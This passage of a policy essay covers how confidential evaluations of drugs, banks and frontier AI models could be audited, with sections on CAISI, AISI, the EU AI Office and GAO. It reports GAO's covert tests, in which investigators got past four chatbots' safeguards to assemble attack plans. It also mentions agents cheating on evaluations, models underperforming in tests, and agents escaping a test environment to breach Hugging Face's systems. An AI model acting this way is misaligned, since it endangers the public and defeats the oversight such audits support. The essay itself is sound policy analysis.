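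The confirmatory trial missed its main goal that October. In June 2024 Marks overruled his reviewers again and extended the approval to most patients aged four and over. The approval was ordinary for patients who could still walk and accelerated for those who could not. Two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure after treatment in 2025, and that November the FDA limited Elevidys to patients who can walk and added its strongest warning.

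A centre head had also approved eteplirsen, another Duchenne drug, on surrogate evidence that did not convince the review team. HHS OIG's audit appeared in January 2025, after both of Marks's decisions, and covered only drugs approved by the drug centre, while Elevidys came from the biologics centre. The decisions therefore do not show that the FDA ignored the audit. They are a better test of the 2022 reforms, which gave the FDA more power over companies but did little to restrain a senior official who disagreed with his own reviewers.

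Marks justified his decisions by pointing out that the disease kills young men and has few treatments, and that the trial's secondary measures favoured the therapy. The FDA published the memoranda explaining his reasoning along with the reviewers' objections, so outsiders could read both sides.

Under HHS OIG's proposed triggers, the reviewers' disagreement would have sent the accelerated approval of June 2024 to the council. Its members might have agreed with Marks, but he would have had to persuade officials who did not work for him. The FDA preferred instead to take advice from the leaders of the centre reviewing the drug, and Marks led that centre.

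## Confidential AI evaluation and who can audit it now

With Elevidys, the public could at least read the reviewers' objections and the memoranda in which Marks overruled them. Governments that test advanced AI models publish much less. The main testing bodies in the United States and Britain don't license models the way the FDA licenses drugs. Companies voluntarily let them test models, often before release, and the testers tell the company and other officials what they find. The European Union's AI Office, however, has legal powers to demand access.

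### What CAISI tests

The Biden administration founded the US testing centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, shows that its name has since changed again. The administration prefers to call AI "super intelligence". Most writing about the centre still uses CAISI.

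On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with CAISI since 2024 and had renegotiated their terms, so all five leading US developers were now taking part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can see how much help the model could give with a dangerous request that the public version might refuse. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. NIST did not list the 40 evaluations, describe their results or report whether any company had changed a model because of them, so outsiders do not know how good the tests were.

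The centre has little money and no legal authority over the companies. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counted about $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year loan, and estimated that the British body had almost six times as much. Congress has not passed a law establishing the centre, and neither the companies nor the rest of the government has to act on its findings.

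In practice they may not have much effect. In the summer of 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer reported that CAISI was only peripherally involved. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but the White House chief of staff, the treasury secretary and others close to the president had more influence over the outcome. An auditor who read CAISI's file might learn what the testers thought of the model but not why the government acted as it did.

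### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented a new executive order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. These people named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials, and said the White House had told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements. CAISI continued testing models and working with other agencies.

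According to AP, members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. AP reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but that is probably too sweeping. The NIST page lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so at least one assessment seems to have come out after the order. NIST has also listed guidance from the centre on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

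An assessment of GLM-5.2 is easier to publish than most, because Z.ai lets anyone download the model and CAISI did not need the company's secrets to test it. The loss of reports on American models that companies share in confidence matters more. In late 2024 the centre and its British counterpart published accounts of their joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so evaluators can publish something useful about such a test without revealing the company's secrets.

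### Executive Order 14409

The order that prompted the halt, Executive Order 14409, sets up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a small group of national security agencies designs the tests and identifies "covered frontier models", those that reach a classified threshold. The government asks participating developers for access to such a model for up to 30 days before they first release it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order does not publicly define a covered model or give criteria for choosing the partners.

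The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no qualified expert outside the process could catch a mistake. The objection is stronger here than it would be at the FDA, where the standard for approving a drug is at least public and a rejected company can argue that its drug met the standard.

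The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking capabilities in early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It had still not released the document on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under FOIA and reached an agreement with the administration that month, but the administration then declined to produce key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). So far the group has done little better than FlyersRights did with the FAA's papers on the 737 MAX, though in that case the public could read the regulations that the aircraft had to meet.

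### Who can audit the American tests

The Commerce Department's inspector general audits CAISI and can read its records, including what companies have given it in confidence. GAO and congressional committees can also examine the centre. But the government now divides AI model testing among several bodies, and no single inspector general covers them all.

| Part of the government | Role in testing AI models | Audit bodies |
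|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Leads unclassified evaluations and manages agreements with developers | Commerce inspector general, GAO, congressional committees |
| NSA, in the Defense Department | Sets the classified cyber standard and decides which models meet it | NSA and Defense inspectors general, GAO within limits on intelligence matters, congressional committees |
| White House offices for cyber and for science policy | Help to direct CAISI and the testing framework | GAO and congressional committees, but no inspector general |

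The defence secretary can stop the Defense Department's inspector general from auditing intelligence matters if national security requires it, but has to tell Congress. The president could try to stop GAO from suing for records of tests on an American company's model by designating the testing as foreign intelligence, though it is not obviously that.

CAISI has been moving closer to the White House, which has no inspector general. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials there to report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying news from The Information, added that six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre.

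On 8 November AP reported, citing two anonymous former government officials, that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The centre also had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in. The White House had forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, days after he took the job in April. His successor, Chris Fall, had resigned after a few months.

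Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, which it plainly needs. Both could happen. The word "informally" should worry an auditor, because the inspector general can read CAISI's messages to the White House, which are Commerce Department records, but a conversation may leave no record. With Plan B, some of the most important evidence of political pressure came out only when officials testified under oath.

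Auditors would also have few rules to measure CAISI against. The inspector general could compare the FAA's work with detailed regulations, but no law sets out what CAISI must test, how thoroughly or whom it must tell. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill the House Science Committee considered in June, would write the centre's responsibilities into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Until Congress passes such a law, an auditor would have to rely on the voluntary agreements, the executive order and any internal procedures CAISI has written.

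AP and Transformer looked closely at the centre's independence in 2026, and neither mentioned an audit of its evaluations by the inspector general or GAO. That is only weak evidence that no audit exists, because auditors do not always publicise work in progress and an audit of classified testing might end in a restricted report.

### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like CAISI, it depends on companies' consent and has no regulatory powers. Companies publish some of its results in system cards, the documents they write about their new models. Transformer noted that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies did not credit to it. Because companies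 write the cards themselves, readers cannot tell whether AISI had further concerns that were left out.

AISI is close to the centre of government too. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. Transformer attributes AISI's influence partly to these links. They are similar to the arrangement that worries CAISI's critics, though there have been no comparable reports of ministers telling AISI to stop publishing.

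The National Audit Office, which audits government departments for Parliament, can audit AISI. Under the National Audit Act 1983, it may examine whether a department uses its resources economically, efficiently and effectively, and it has a right to the documents it reasonably needs from the department's files. It could therefore read AISI's test reports and anything a company had sent the institute, but it has no general right to search the company's own records. Because the Act also bars it from questioning the merits of policy objectives, it could examine whether AISI tests models competently and whether anyone uses the results, but not whether the government should have made testing compulsory.

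The audit office reports to the House of Commons, where the Public Accounts Committee considers many of its findings. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also oversees the department. Select committees can send for people, papers and records, but under government guidance civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers. So a minister who wants to protect a company's data can tell officials to decline to answer in public or to offer the information in confidence.

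In May 2024 the science committee wrote that it was concerned by suggestions that AISI had been unable to test some companies' models before release. It wanted the government to name any developer that had refused access. The answer would have helped show whether the institute could do its job, but the committee was not auditing the tests AISI had carried out. The National Audit Office's report on AI that year covered government departments' own use of the technology. It is unclear whether either body has ever examined a confidential model evaluation.

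### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is closer to a regulator. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful ones. The Commission can demand documents from a company and evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model through an interface or to the model's source code. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

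The Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and source code, so the public is unlikely to see most of an evaluation. The European Court of Auditors could still obtain what it needed. It could ask whether the Office had enough qualified staff or managed its outside experts' conflicts of interest, as it did with the EMA. But if the Commission relied heavily on outside experts, some of the reasoning behind an evaluation might be missing from the Commission's file.

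The European Ombudsman could read the confidential file on a particular evaluation, for example if a campaign group complained that the Office had ignored evidence about a model, or if a company complained that the Office had treated it unfairly.

The Court of Auditors' 2024 special report on AI examined EU investment and coordination. The Commission did not yet have any power to enforce the rules on models. At the end of 2026 it had held those powers for only a few months, and there may not yet have been a completed evaluation to audit. As in Britain, it is unclear whether either EU audit body has examined an evaluation.

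### GAO's covert tests of AI products

GAO has itself tested AI products for dangerous capabilities. Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, asked it to describe how people could misuse commercial AI tools to harm national security and the economy. The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), and GAO released its 61-page report on 18 November.

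In the spring of 2026, GAO's investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. MeriTalk (2026) reported that they chose the four using survey and web traffic data. They tested each platform once, randomly assigning two to a scenario about a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage.

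All four platforms gave information that could help someone plan an attack, each in less than 12 hours, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Every platform's safeguards intervened at some point, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but none kept the investigators from getting usable information. GAO checked what it could through research, site visits and expert interviews, and judged the resulting plans largely viable.

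One date proposed in the plans did not match any scheduled event, and some maps were inaccurate, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). GAO did not test every instruction and stressed that it had not assessed whether a real attack would succeed.

MeriTalk noted that investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the rest. GAO pointed to the explanation in its methodology and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information an attacker could use. That reply answers whether the safeguards failed, but not how much of the plan came from ChatGPT.

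Anthropic's more basic objection was that GAO had not measured how much further a person could get with AI than without it. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but told the company that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. Yet GAO claims in the summary on its website that the platforms turned existing information into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". GAO timed the work done with AI but did not have anyone attempt the same task without it, so the "weeks or months" figure is an estimate.

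GAO accepted Anthropic's other objections, agreeing that its tests captured one moment, involved too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between platforms. The tests do show that determined investigators got past the safeguards on each of four widely used products at least once. Because those safeguards are meant to prevent mass casualties, this is a serious finding even without a failure rate.

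All four companies replied that their products had improved since the spring. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, argued that GAO's paid U.S. accounts had a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer answers. The new model refused the requests behind three responses that OpenAI admitted had fallen short of its policies. GAO did not verify OpenAI's check.

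Kevin Walsh, who led the work at GAO, described discussing more than 300 of the investigators' prompts with one of the companies. The company counted about a third of the answers as benign and another third as refusals, with many of the rest steering the user towards something less harmful. Walsh thought this almost amounted to showing off the safeguards. A high refusal rate is not very reassuring when someone can keep asking and may need only a few useful answers.

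GAO withheld the prompts, its investigators' techniques, the specific instructions the platforms produced and the name of the platform behind each result. It feared that publishing these details would help others repeat the tests. It had left technical details out of its public audit of the FDA's computer security for a similar reason.

Here too, secrecy makes the findings harder to check. Anthropic wrote that it could not verify them, and it asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce them and strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. OpenAI evidently knew which requests to run again. The public has to trust GAO's account of the results and cannot tell which product did what.

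GAO was auditing products here, not a regulator, which is unusual for it. Walsh explained in a GAO video that it made no recommendations because it had reviewed private companies' platforms. GAO did not need a legal right of access, since anyone can open an account. This is an advantage over auditors who have to negotiate for files, but it works only for products already on sale. GAO could not have tested an unreleased model this way, or the kind of version without safeguards that companies give CAISI.

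The tests also don't show whether the government's own testers had done their job. CAISI may have tested the same models before release, found the same weaknesses and warned the companies, or it may never have looked for them. Its official page lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks it focuses on, so bombs and physical attacks on the grid may not have been a priority. GAO would have to read CAISI's file to find out. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, could ask GAO to do this. She has promised that one of the committee's first hearings will be about AI risks.

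### Auditors who examine the companies

Many of the auditors that politicians and AI companies discussed in 2026 would examine the companies rather than CAISI. In September Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump that month covers internal controls and an external auditor. AP reported that the administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies, and the companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them.

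California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, but does not require them to commission an audit. A draft bill in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, would require frontier companies to have a licensed auditor, but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. Its sponsors had not formally introduced it when Transformer described it in July.

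The same draft would move CAISI out of NIST and have it license and oversee the auditors. CAISI would then be somewhat like the FAA, which supervises Boeing's unit members and relies on much of their work. The Commerce inspector general could examine how well CAISI supervised these private auditors, as the transportation inspector general examined the FAA's supervision of delegated work in 2011 and 2015.

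An evaluator embedded at OpenAI might see what the company sent CAISI and what CAISI sent back. That could be valuable, because much of the evidence on the 737 MAX and Aduhelm was in company records. But the evaluator would have no right to read what CAISI's staff wrote to one another or to the White House, and no duty to report to Congress.

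## Whether such audits would work for AI evaluation

Inspectors general and GAO have the powers that an embedded evaluator lacks. In principle, they could hold CAISI to account without anyone publishing its test results.

### The case for audit in place of disclosure

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders cannot tell from published information alone whether to trust an AI company, because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. In other industries, independent auditors read private records and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Brundage and colleagues want private firms to do the same for AI companies.

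The argument also applies to a government evaluator such as CAISI. Its files contain AI companies' secrets and probably some hazardous material, such as prompts that got a model to help with an attack. These files can't be published safely, but an auditor could read them, compare how CAISI handled different models and publish only a judgement.

Each additional reader makes a leak slightly more likely, even if that reader has a legal right to the files, and a leaked attack method could do more harm than a leaked drug formula. To reduce the risk, a few cleared auditors could read the most dangerous material at CAISI's offices and take no copies. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for audits of companies, where only part of the audit team would see certain information, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

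An auditor's clearest advantage over the public is being able to compare cases. Someone who reads one published evaluation cannot tell whether CAISI tested another company's model for half as long, or dropped a test that the company disliked. An auditor with all the files could find out, as long as CAISI's staff wrote these things down.

The argument for these audits is weakest on one point, which is that the auditor would publish only its judgement. If it concluded that CAISI had underestimated a model's ability to help design a pathogen, the public would have to take the conclusion on trust. But the auditor would have less reason than CAISI to defend the tests, because it didn't run them, and a congressional committee could ask for the evidence.

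Unlike an audit, disclosure also lets many researchers look for errors in an evaluation, including errors that an auditor would not think to check for, and lets other evaluators copy its methods.

### What each kind of audit would need

The audits of drug and aircraft regulators suggest four designs, which would need different records from an AI evaluator and catch different failures.

| Audit design | What the auditor would need | Failure it could catch |
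|---|---|---|
| Peer comparison | For every evaluation, the model version, the tests, the time and access allowed, any staff objections and who received the results | CAISI gave one company's model an easier test than the others |
| Post-incident audit | The whole file on one model, including logs, drafts and messages, and interviews with the testers | A warning never reached the people who needed it |
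| Parliamentary inquiry | The evaluator's correspondence with the company and the White House, and their own copies of it | The company withheld information, or officials softened a finding |
| The auditor's own tests | The model that CAISI tested, the prompts, the scoring software and enough computing power | The evaluator's result was wrong |

A peer comparison cannot reveal a weakness that all the evaluations share. If CAISI never tested for a particular danger, its files would all look alike, much as the later Duchenne drugs looked normal after eteplirsen set the precedent. A post-incident audit could reveal that gap, but only after the danger caused harm. A committee is best placed to question the White House, which has no inspector general.

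An auditor would have to run its own tests to avoid taking the evaluator's results as given. To check CAISI's work on an unreleased model, the auditor would need the same version of the model, which it would probably have to get from the company.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied how much access such an auditor would need. They simulated auditors by training small neural networks, called probes, to answer a question about another model. They varied the size of the probe, how much of the model's internal workings it could access and how many queries it could make, then measured how well the probe did under each combination.

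How much deeper access helped depended on what the audit was testing. More queries and a larger probe helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a model's average predictions differed between two groups. But deeper access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. In a test of whether probes could detect lies by four large language models, access to one internal layer was crucial, while more queries and larger probes helped modestly.

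An auditor checking an average score could therefore accept less access in return for more test runs, but more runs probably would not make up for less access if the auditor suspected that a company had doctored the answers it gave CAISI. These results are only a rough guide, because in the experiments on group differences and doctored answers, Goyal and colleagues used small models they had trained themselves.

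### Sampling 40 evaluations

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 (UPI, 2026). Suppose it had completed exactly 40 and three were flawed. The number three is made up, because nobody outside the government knows how many of the real evaluations have problems.

If an auditor reads 10 files chosen at random, the chance that the sample misses all three flawed ones is

(30 × 29 × 28) / (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 0.41.

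If 3 of 40 evaluations are flawed and an auditor reads the files for 10 chosen at random, the chance of missing all three is 30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38, or about 41%. The auditor therefore has about a 59% chance of reading at least one flawed file. Reading 20 files raises that chance to about 88%, and reaching 95% takes 25 files.

Even if an audit of 20 of the 40 evaluations found nothing wrong, some of the other 20 could be flawed. If four of the 40 were flawed, the sample would miss all four about 5% of the time. With so few evaluations, the auditor might do better to read all of them, though HHS OIG could not practically do the same with 278 drugs.

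These figures assume that the auditor recognises every flawed evaluation they read. The next table shows the chance of catching at least one of the three flawed evaluations if the auditor sometimes misses a flaw.

| Chance of recognising each flawed file | 10 files read | 20 files read | All 40 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59% | 88% | 100% |
| 50% | 33% | 58% | 88% |
| 20% | 14% | 27% | 49% |

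An auditor who recognises half the flawed evaluations and reads all 40 does about as well as one who recognises every flaw and reads only 20. Greater expertise can therefore help as much as doubling the sample. The table also assumes that missing one flaw does not make the auditor more likely to miss another. If all three flaws have the same cause and the auditor does not understand it, reading more files will not help.

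### Recognising a flawed evaluation

A flawed AI evaluation can look orderly on paper. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by AP, gave the example of an AI agent asked to book a flight. Older testing methods check only whether the agent booked the right flight, so they can miss a huge mistake it made along the way. To find the mistake, someone has to read every step the agent took.

An auditor would therefore need the logs of each test as well as the final report. The logs also matter because an agent can get a good score by cheating, for example by finding the answers instead of solving the problem. CAISI's researchers know about this, and the centre's page on the NIST site lists a research post called "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations". An auditor could at least check whether staff looked for cheating in each evaluation and what they did when they found it.

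A model can also do worse in a test than it would for an attacker, perhaps because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. This may be harder to notice, because the log would show only a model failing at a task. The auditor would have to know how well the model might have done in a better test.

Experts may also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Kapoor told AP that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Without one, an auditor who calls an evaluation inadequate may only be taking one side in a dispute among researchers. GAO avoided this problem in its Plan B audit by counting votes and signatures, but similar counts for CAISI would show only that an evaluation was unusual.

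### How US law audits bank supervision after a failure

US bank supervision is also confidential, and the law requires an audit of it after a bank's costly failure. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (least worrying) to 5 (most worrying), both overall and on points such as liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals. The ratings are secret, partly because news of a bad one could alarm depositors.

When a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation protects insured depositors through its Deposit Insurance Fund. If the fund's estimated loss is more than $50 million, the U.S. Code requires the inspector general of the agency that supervised the bank to review that supervision. The inspector general has six months to write a report that explains the loss and recommends how to prevent another. GAO and any member of Congress who asks receive a copy. GAO also reviews these reports to recommend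 improvements in supervision.

The same law sets in advance how much of the report the public may see. If someone requests it under FOIA, the agency cannot withhold passages on the usual grounds that they reveal internal deliberation or confidential information about the bank. It can still withhold trade secrets and the names of most customers.

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. The FDIC estimated the loss at about $20 billion and later revised it to about $16.1 billion. The Federal Reserve's inspector general began work in March, received formal notice of the loss on 12 May and finished on 25 September. The auditors read examination reports, examiners' working papers and correspondence, and interviewed 25 officials and staff.

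According to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the bank's assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. The bank put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so most depositors had a strong reason to take their money out at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they asked to withdraw about $42 billion.

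SVB's examiners inspected the bank as often as the rules required, so their work would have passed a simple process audit. But they gave the bank the best possible rating for liquidity in three successive full examinations. When it failed, its overall rating was 3, which by definition meant failure was unlikely.

The Federal Reserve OIG also found that the Federal Reserve's surveillance staff had identified SVB as having some of the largest unrealised losses on its bonds, and had put its parent company on a watch list by June 2022. The examiners never carried out a dedicated review of the bank's interest-rate risk. They eventually scheduled one for May 2023, but the bank failed two months before then. As with MCAS, the agency had the information, but it did not have enough effect on the people doing the review.

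The inspector general's report prints SVB's confidential ratings year by year. It also explains why SVB's chief executive stayed on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised SVB, after officials had discussed downgrading his bank. Officials considered removing him but feared this would reveal confidential information and signal the bank's decline to the market. The auditors heard of no sign that he had influenced supervision, but thought his position looked like a conflict of interest.

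This was partly a merits review, because the auditors judged that the ratings did not match the bank's true condition and that examiners should have acted sooner. They could measure the examiners' work against a detailed manual. They also knew what had later happened to the bank, and Banking Dive quoted their acknowledgement that they had identified the missed chances "with the benefit of hindsight".

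When a review is triggered automatically rather than by a politician's request, the inspector general cannot easily avoid an embarrassing case, and the agency cannot complain that its critics chose the subject. Failures that attract less attention also get reviewed. For example, the FDIC OIG (2025) reviewed supervision of Republic First Bank, whose failure in April 2024 cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $667 million, and made four recommendations.

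Mandatory reviews also take auditors' time. Congress raised the loss threshold for these reviews to $200 million for 2010 and 2011, then lowered it in stages to $50 million. In 2012 the FDIC OIG reported that the higher threshold and a fall in bank failures had substantially reduced its mandatory work. The current law allows a temporary threshold of $75 million if an inspector general certifies that more than 30 failures needing review are likely in the next year and would hinder the office's other oversight.

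### A trigger for AI evaluators

Congress could require a similar audit of CAISI or the NSA after a serious incident involving a model that either had tested. The inspector general would ask what the evaluators had found, whom they had told and whether they should have found more. A six-month deadline would keep the audit from taking years.

Choosing the trigger would be harder for AI than for banks, where accountants can estimate the loss to an insurance fund. An AI incident may cause no death or measurable loss and still reveal a serious weakness in testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues note that the breach did not have to be reported under California's SB 53, which defines critical safety incidents narrowly and mainly covers harm from models outside evaluations. A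 federal trigger with the same wording would not have covered the breach either.

A better trigger might include any unauthorised intrusion into outside systems and any discovery that a model has a dangerous ability the government's tests missed. Someone other than the evaluator should decide whether an incident qualifies. The FDIC's inspector general, for instance, notified the Federal Reserve's inspector general that the loss on SVB was large enough to qualify.

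The disclosure rule for banks would be harder to apply to AI. Publishing SVB's ratings could no longer cause a run, because the bank had already failed. An AI company normally survives an incident, and the weakness that caused it may exist in other models still in use. The law could still let the auditor publish what officials said to one another about the test, while protecting technical details that would help an attacker.

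An audit after an incident is also limited because it examines only the evaluations that went badly. Inspectors general did not have to review the supervision of banks that survived, so a review like the one of SVB's supervision cannot show how often examiners made the same mistakes without anyone losing money. Auditing a random sample of CAISI's other files would provide a comparison.

### Obstacles and how auditors might get round them

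CAISI does not approve or reject models, so an auditor has no licensing decision to examine. The auditor could still review any ratings CAISI gives, its choice of what to examine and any delays before it acts. The inspector general audited the same things in the supervision of SVB, which bank examiners did not license each year either.

Auditors could examine the NSA's decisions about whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". An auditor with the right clearance could compare each decision with the classified threshold and check whether the NSA had treated similar models alike.

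Company records are harder to reach, and a company may allow little when access depends on its consent. In the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, according to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

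An inspector general can subpoena a company, which those researchers could not do. But while testing is voluntary, a company that fears a subpoena may share less with CAISI or stop taking part. The government could reduce this risk by writing the auditor's access into its agreements with developers, so that companies know the terms before they hand over a model. If companies refused those terms, the government would have to choose between testing with weak oversight and not testing at all, unless Congress made testing compulsory.

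Comparison is difficult because CAISI has tested only a few dozen models, and its tests presumably change as the models improve. Comparing its results with those of its British counterpart on the same models would provide more cases, but this may be getting harder. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them, according to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report citing Politico. Anthropic had not given the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, though the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

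An auditor could still compare simple features of the process, as GAO did with Plan B, such as how many days CAISI had with each model, how often the company objected to a test and how often managers changed the testers' conclusions. The auditor could also compare CAISI's predictions about each model with what people later managed to do with it, which would test CAISI's judgement more directly than comparing paperwork.

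Few people have the expertise to judge AI evaluations, and most audit offices cannot match AI companies' salaries. GAO has studied how federal agencies buy AI and has tested chatbots, but neither project required it to judge another evaluator's methods. Inspectors general can hire consultants, as the transportation inspector general did for its audits of delegation, but many of the best-qualified AI consultants will have worked for the AI companies or for CAISI.

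The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, assess models under the classified process. It argues that these centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and do not depend on AI developers for money. The centres would be assessors rather than auditors, because cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, but an inspector general could borrow their experts.

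These centres are more independent of the companies than of the government. The Federation considers their existing work with the agencies that run the classified process an advantage, and it probably is for testing models, but it would be a drawback in an audit of the NSA. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and the Federation wants that department, as the sponsor, to appoint the centres. An inspector general who relied on the centres would at least need to exclude anyone who had worked on the tests under review.

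Time is also an obstacle, since companies replace their models within months while audits can take years. By the time GAO published its covert tests, the companies could reply that they had newer models. But audits can be faster. The inspector general finished the SVB review about four and a half months after the formal notice, and the French inspectors spent six weeks on Mediator.

A late audit can still be useful if it examines the evaluator and not the model. A finding that CAISI's staff did not read the logs of their 2026 tests would matter for the models they test in 2027. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and automatically withdraw the finding when those conditions no longer apply. They would combine periodic reviews of slow-changing matters, such as management, with extra reviews after a major release or incident.

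Audits would also take up staff time at CAISI, which is a very small centre. An inquiry like the one into Aduhelm, which involved half a million pages, could occupy much of its staff. Having testers fill in a standard record during each evaluation would take less work than reconstructing events later, and would make a peer comparison possible.

### Who checks the auditor

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) shows the risk of relying on one auditor's account. In its own review, published seven weeks after the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers and its own supervisors, who had not acted forcefully enough. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the inspector general later criticized the supervisory staff more strongly. The inspector general also put less blame on looser regulation, and did not fault the less assertive culture that the internal review had attributed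 to Randal Quarles, a former head of supervision.

Both reviews had access to the confidential file, yet they disagreed about why supervision had failed. The cause determines the remedy, which is better training if examiners failed and new rules if the existing ones were weak. Outsiders could examine the disagreement because both reports were public. The Federal Reserve had also released what Shearman, another law firm, called "a trove of confidential supervisory information". If there had been only a one-page verdict, nobody outside the government would have known there was anything to dispute.

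Brundage and colleagues want a separate body to supervise private AI auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would help with private firms that depend on fees from the companies they audit. It would be less suited to GAO or an inspector general, who already answer to Congress. Other experts could still review their technical work before publication.

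Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, which would show readers how much an auditor had taken on trust. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but they say the top two levels are not yet feasible. A public auditor of CAISI could adopt a similar scale, for example by stating whether it had relied on the centre's summaries, read the logs or repeated the tests. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and might benefit from more demand for audits, but this proposal would make weak audits easier to spot.

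Other researchers doubt that any auditor chosen by the people it examines is enough. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews this literature and reports that, according to a growing number of studies, evaluation evidence is credible only if outsiders can scrutinise models independently of developers. At present developers decide who gets access, and researchers who probe a model risk losing access or facing legal threats. Some researchers therefore want a "safe harbour", a legal protection for people who test models in good faith.

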